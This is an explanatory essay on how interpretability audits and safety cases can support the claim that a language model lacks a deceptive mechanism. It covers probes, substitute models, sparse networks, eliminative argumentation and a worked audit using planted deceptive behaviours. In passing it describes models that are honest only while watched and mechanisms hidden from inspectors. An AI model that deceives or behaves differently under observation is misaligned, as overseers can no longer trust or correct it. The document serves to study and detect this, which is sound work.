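A layer of defense can be useful without being complete. Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, has a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and screens all traffic for signs of cybersecurity work. It passes anything suspicious to a second model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Researchers can define this danger in advance and collect examples of harmful requests, so they can measure the share that the whole system catches. Anthropic reports that the system got the top score on the company's own test. Nobody has a comparable set of examples of real, unplanted deception by a model like this one.

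Partial inspection can also do harm if it makes people overconfident. Barez and colleagues describe a team that checks a model's top 1,000 features, finds nothing critical and calls the model safer. If the dictionary of features were as large as the biggest one for Sonnet, the team would have checked about 0.003% of it. If the team chose features by how often or how strongly they were active, it would also have been most likely to skip a dangerous feature that is rarely active.

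### When researchers inspect a substitute

Some of the most detailed accounts of language models, including those from circuit tracing, describe a more readable substitute for the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that these accounts apply to the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. The paper compares the substitute to a laboratory animal that researchers study to understand another species.

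A substitute model can match the original's outputs while computing them by a different method. According to Barez and colleagues, a low reconstruction loss does not rule this out either. A danger could therefore be absent from the substitute but present in the original.

The imitation is also imperfect. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that their best substitute chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, they added a correction for the difference but did not explain what the correction contained. If a harmful mechanism were in the correction, the traced circuit would not show it.

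Researchers can test the substitute by intervening on the original. When one of Anthropic's models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace showed an intermediate step that represented Texas. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* defends this check on the grounds that, although the features belong to the substitute, the original produces the answer, so a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that failed to appear.

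This check works only for mechanisms that the substitute contains. If the substitute has no feature for a mechanism, researchers have nothing to replace and no prediction to test. Interventions can therefore confirm that the Texas step is there, but not that a deceptive step is missing. An adversary might also exploit this gap. Ladner and Althoff warn that the fragility of readable substitutes could in principle guide someone who wants a misleading interpretation.

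### The case for aiming at complete understanding

Difficulties like these have led some researchers to settle for useful partial results, but others still want to explain whole networks. Barez and colleagues call the first approach pragmatic and the second ambitious, and list them among six orientations in the field, each with its own assumptions and trade-offs.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, defended the ambitious approach in a December 2025 essay. He argued that mechanistic understanding is most valuable when two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same outputs. For example, a model that is honest and a model that is honest only while someone is watching may pass the same tests. He also argued that solutions based on understanding why something happens are more likely to keep working in new situations. A partial method could distinguish the two models only if it covered the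 part where they differ.

The strongest support for this view comes from networks built to be understood. A month earlier, Gao and colleagues had published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers with almost all the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then searched each network for the smallest part, or circuit, that could do a simple task, such as closing a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that did the tasks equally well.

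For the quotation marks, one neuron detected a mark and another distinguished single from double. An attention head then copied the type to the end of the text. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and removing the circuit made the network fail. An inspector could read every connection into such a circuit, but in practice could not do this for a neuron with thousands of inputs.

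Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with the same ability. Each circuit also explains only one task, so most of the network remains unexplained. They also tried linking a sparse network to an existing ordinary one to help explain the ordinary one. The sparse network would then be a substitute for the original, which might still contain a mechanism that the substitute lacks.

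The ambitious programme has not yet justified a claim of absence about any large model. But it is the only approach that could justify the strongest claim, that no mechanism of a given kind exists. Work on sparse networks shows that the difficulty depends partly on how developers build the network. Meanwhile, safety engineers have a way to argue from incomplete knowledge.

### Listing the reasons for doubt

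Eliminative argumentation is a way of writing a safety case by listing the reasons to doubt each claim and then trying to remove them. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein described it in a 2015 report for the Software Engineering Institute. Forty years earlier, Goodenough and Gerhart had proved that suitable tests could show the absence of errors. Eliminative argumentation is meant for cases where nobody has such a proof.

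The method calls a reason for doubt a defeater. A defeater can be a reason why the claim may be false, the evidence may be unsound, or the claim may not follow even from sound evidence. For example, the claim that a light will come on when someone presses the switch could be false because the bulb is dead, the power is off or nobody has connected the switch. Trying the bulb in another lamp removes the first doubt, unless that lamp takes a different voltage, which is a doubt about the evidence. The people building the argument keep adding doubts and evidence until each line of argument ends in something that nobody sees a reason to question, or in a doubt that they cannot remove.

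If they have removed two of the three doubts about the light, they write their confidence as 2|3. The remaining doubt could be by far the most likely one, so this is not a probability of two thirds. If a visitor then points out that the room has a master switch, which might be off, the figure becomes 2|4. The light is no less likely to work, but the argument now describes the situation better. An author who wants a good score has a reason to stop thinking of doubts, so the figure means little unless sceptical readers can add to the list.

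Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby build on this idea in a framework called Assurance 2.0. They judge a safety case by how well the evidence and reasoning support the claim, which doubts people have raised and how they resolved them, and which doubts remain. They set a high standard for the argument but accept that the world is too uncertain to resolve every doubt. People may decide that a remaining doubt is acceptable or unavoidable, as long as they do so deliberately and record the decision in the case.

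They also want the evidence to have enough weight. One measure they discuss, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence $E$ would be if the claim $C$ were true and if it were false:

$$\log_{10} \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

Suppose $E$ is "the search found nothing" and $C$ is "the model lacks this mechanism". If there are no false alarms, the weight of $E$ as evidence for $C$ is $-\log_{10}(1-Se)$, where $Se$ is the sensitivity of the search. The weight is 1 if the search detects 90% of cases, about 0.05 if it detects 10%, and zero if it could never have found the mechanism, however much work went into the search.

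Small residual doubts can add up. If a case leaves ten independent doubts unresolved because each has only a 2% chance of being serious, the chance that at least one is serious is about 18%. Reviewers therefore need to consider the doubts together as well as individually. Nobody can show that a list of doubts is complete, and the same is true of a hazard list.

Anthropic has also published a critical review of its own risk assessment, which it had a Claude model write, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review said that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. An eliminative argument would list both failures as defeaters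 beside the claims they weaken, so that readers could see which conclusions the failures affect.

### One claim rewritten

"The model has no mechanism for deception" gives a reader nothing to check. Suppose that it came from the following imaginary audit. With the evidence included, the claim might read:

Auditors trained sparse autoencoders on layers 20, 30 and 40 of a 60-layer model and ran them on 100,000 English conversations, drawn at random from one month of use. They found no feature or circuit that led the model to tell users something it represented as false. The same procedure found 18 of 20 deceptive behaviours that other researchers had planted in copies of the model. Its detection rate for behaviours like those is therefore at least 72%, with 95% confidence. Four doubts about these results remain.

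The doubts would follow:

| Reason for doubt | What the auditors did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The audited model may differ from the released one | Compared the two sets of weights | Removed |
| Some planted behaviours may not have taken hold | Confirmed each one in the model's answers | Removed |
| Some entries may have the wrong label | Had people relabel 500 random entries, and 10 labels changed | Accepted, with about 2% of labels in doubt |
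| The mechanism may be readable only in the other 57 layers | Nothing yet | Open |
| The mechanism may be in the reconstruction error | Nothing yet | Open |
| The mechanism may act only on inputs that nobody sent that month | Nothing yet | Open |
| Deception that arises in training may be harder to detect than planted deception | No known cases to test | Open |

In Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's notation, the confidence is 2|7, meaning that two of the seven listed doubts have been removed. More dictionaries would reduce the doubt about layers, and tests by people trying to provoke deception would reduce the doubt about inputs. More computing time would not remove the last doubt, because nobody has a collection of models in which deception arose on its own.

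A developer can work out how much an unresolved doubt weakens a negative result by assuming the worst about it. Suppose the auditors thought before searching that there was a 10% chance of a deceptive mechanism. If every such mechanism resembled the planted ones, the search's guaranteed sensitivity would be 72%, and finding nothing would reduce the chance to about 3%. If only half did, and the search could never detect the others, its guaranteed sensitivity would be 36%, and finding nothing would reduce the chance to between 6% and 7%. If none did, the chance would still be 10%.
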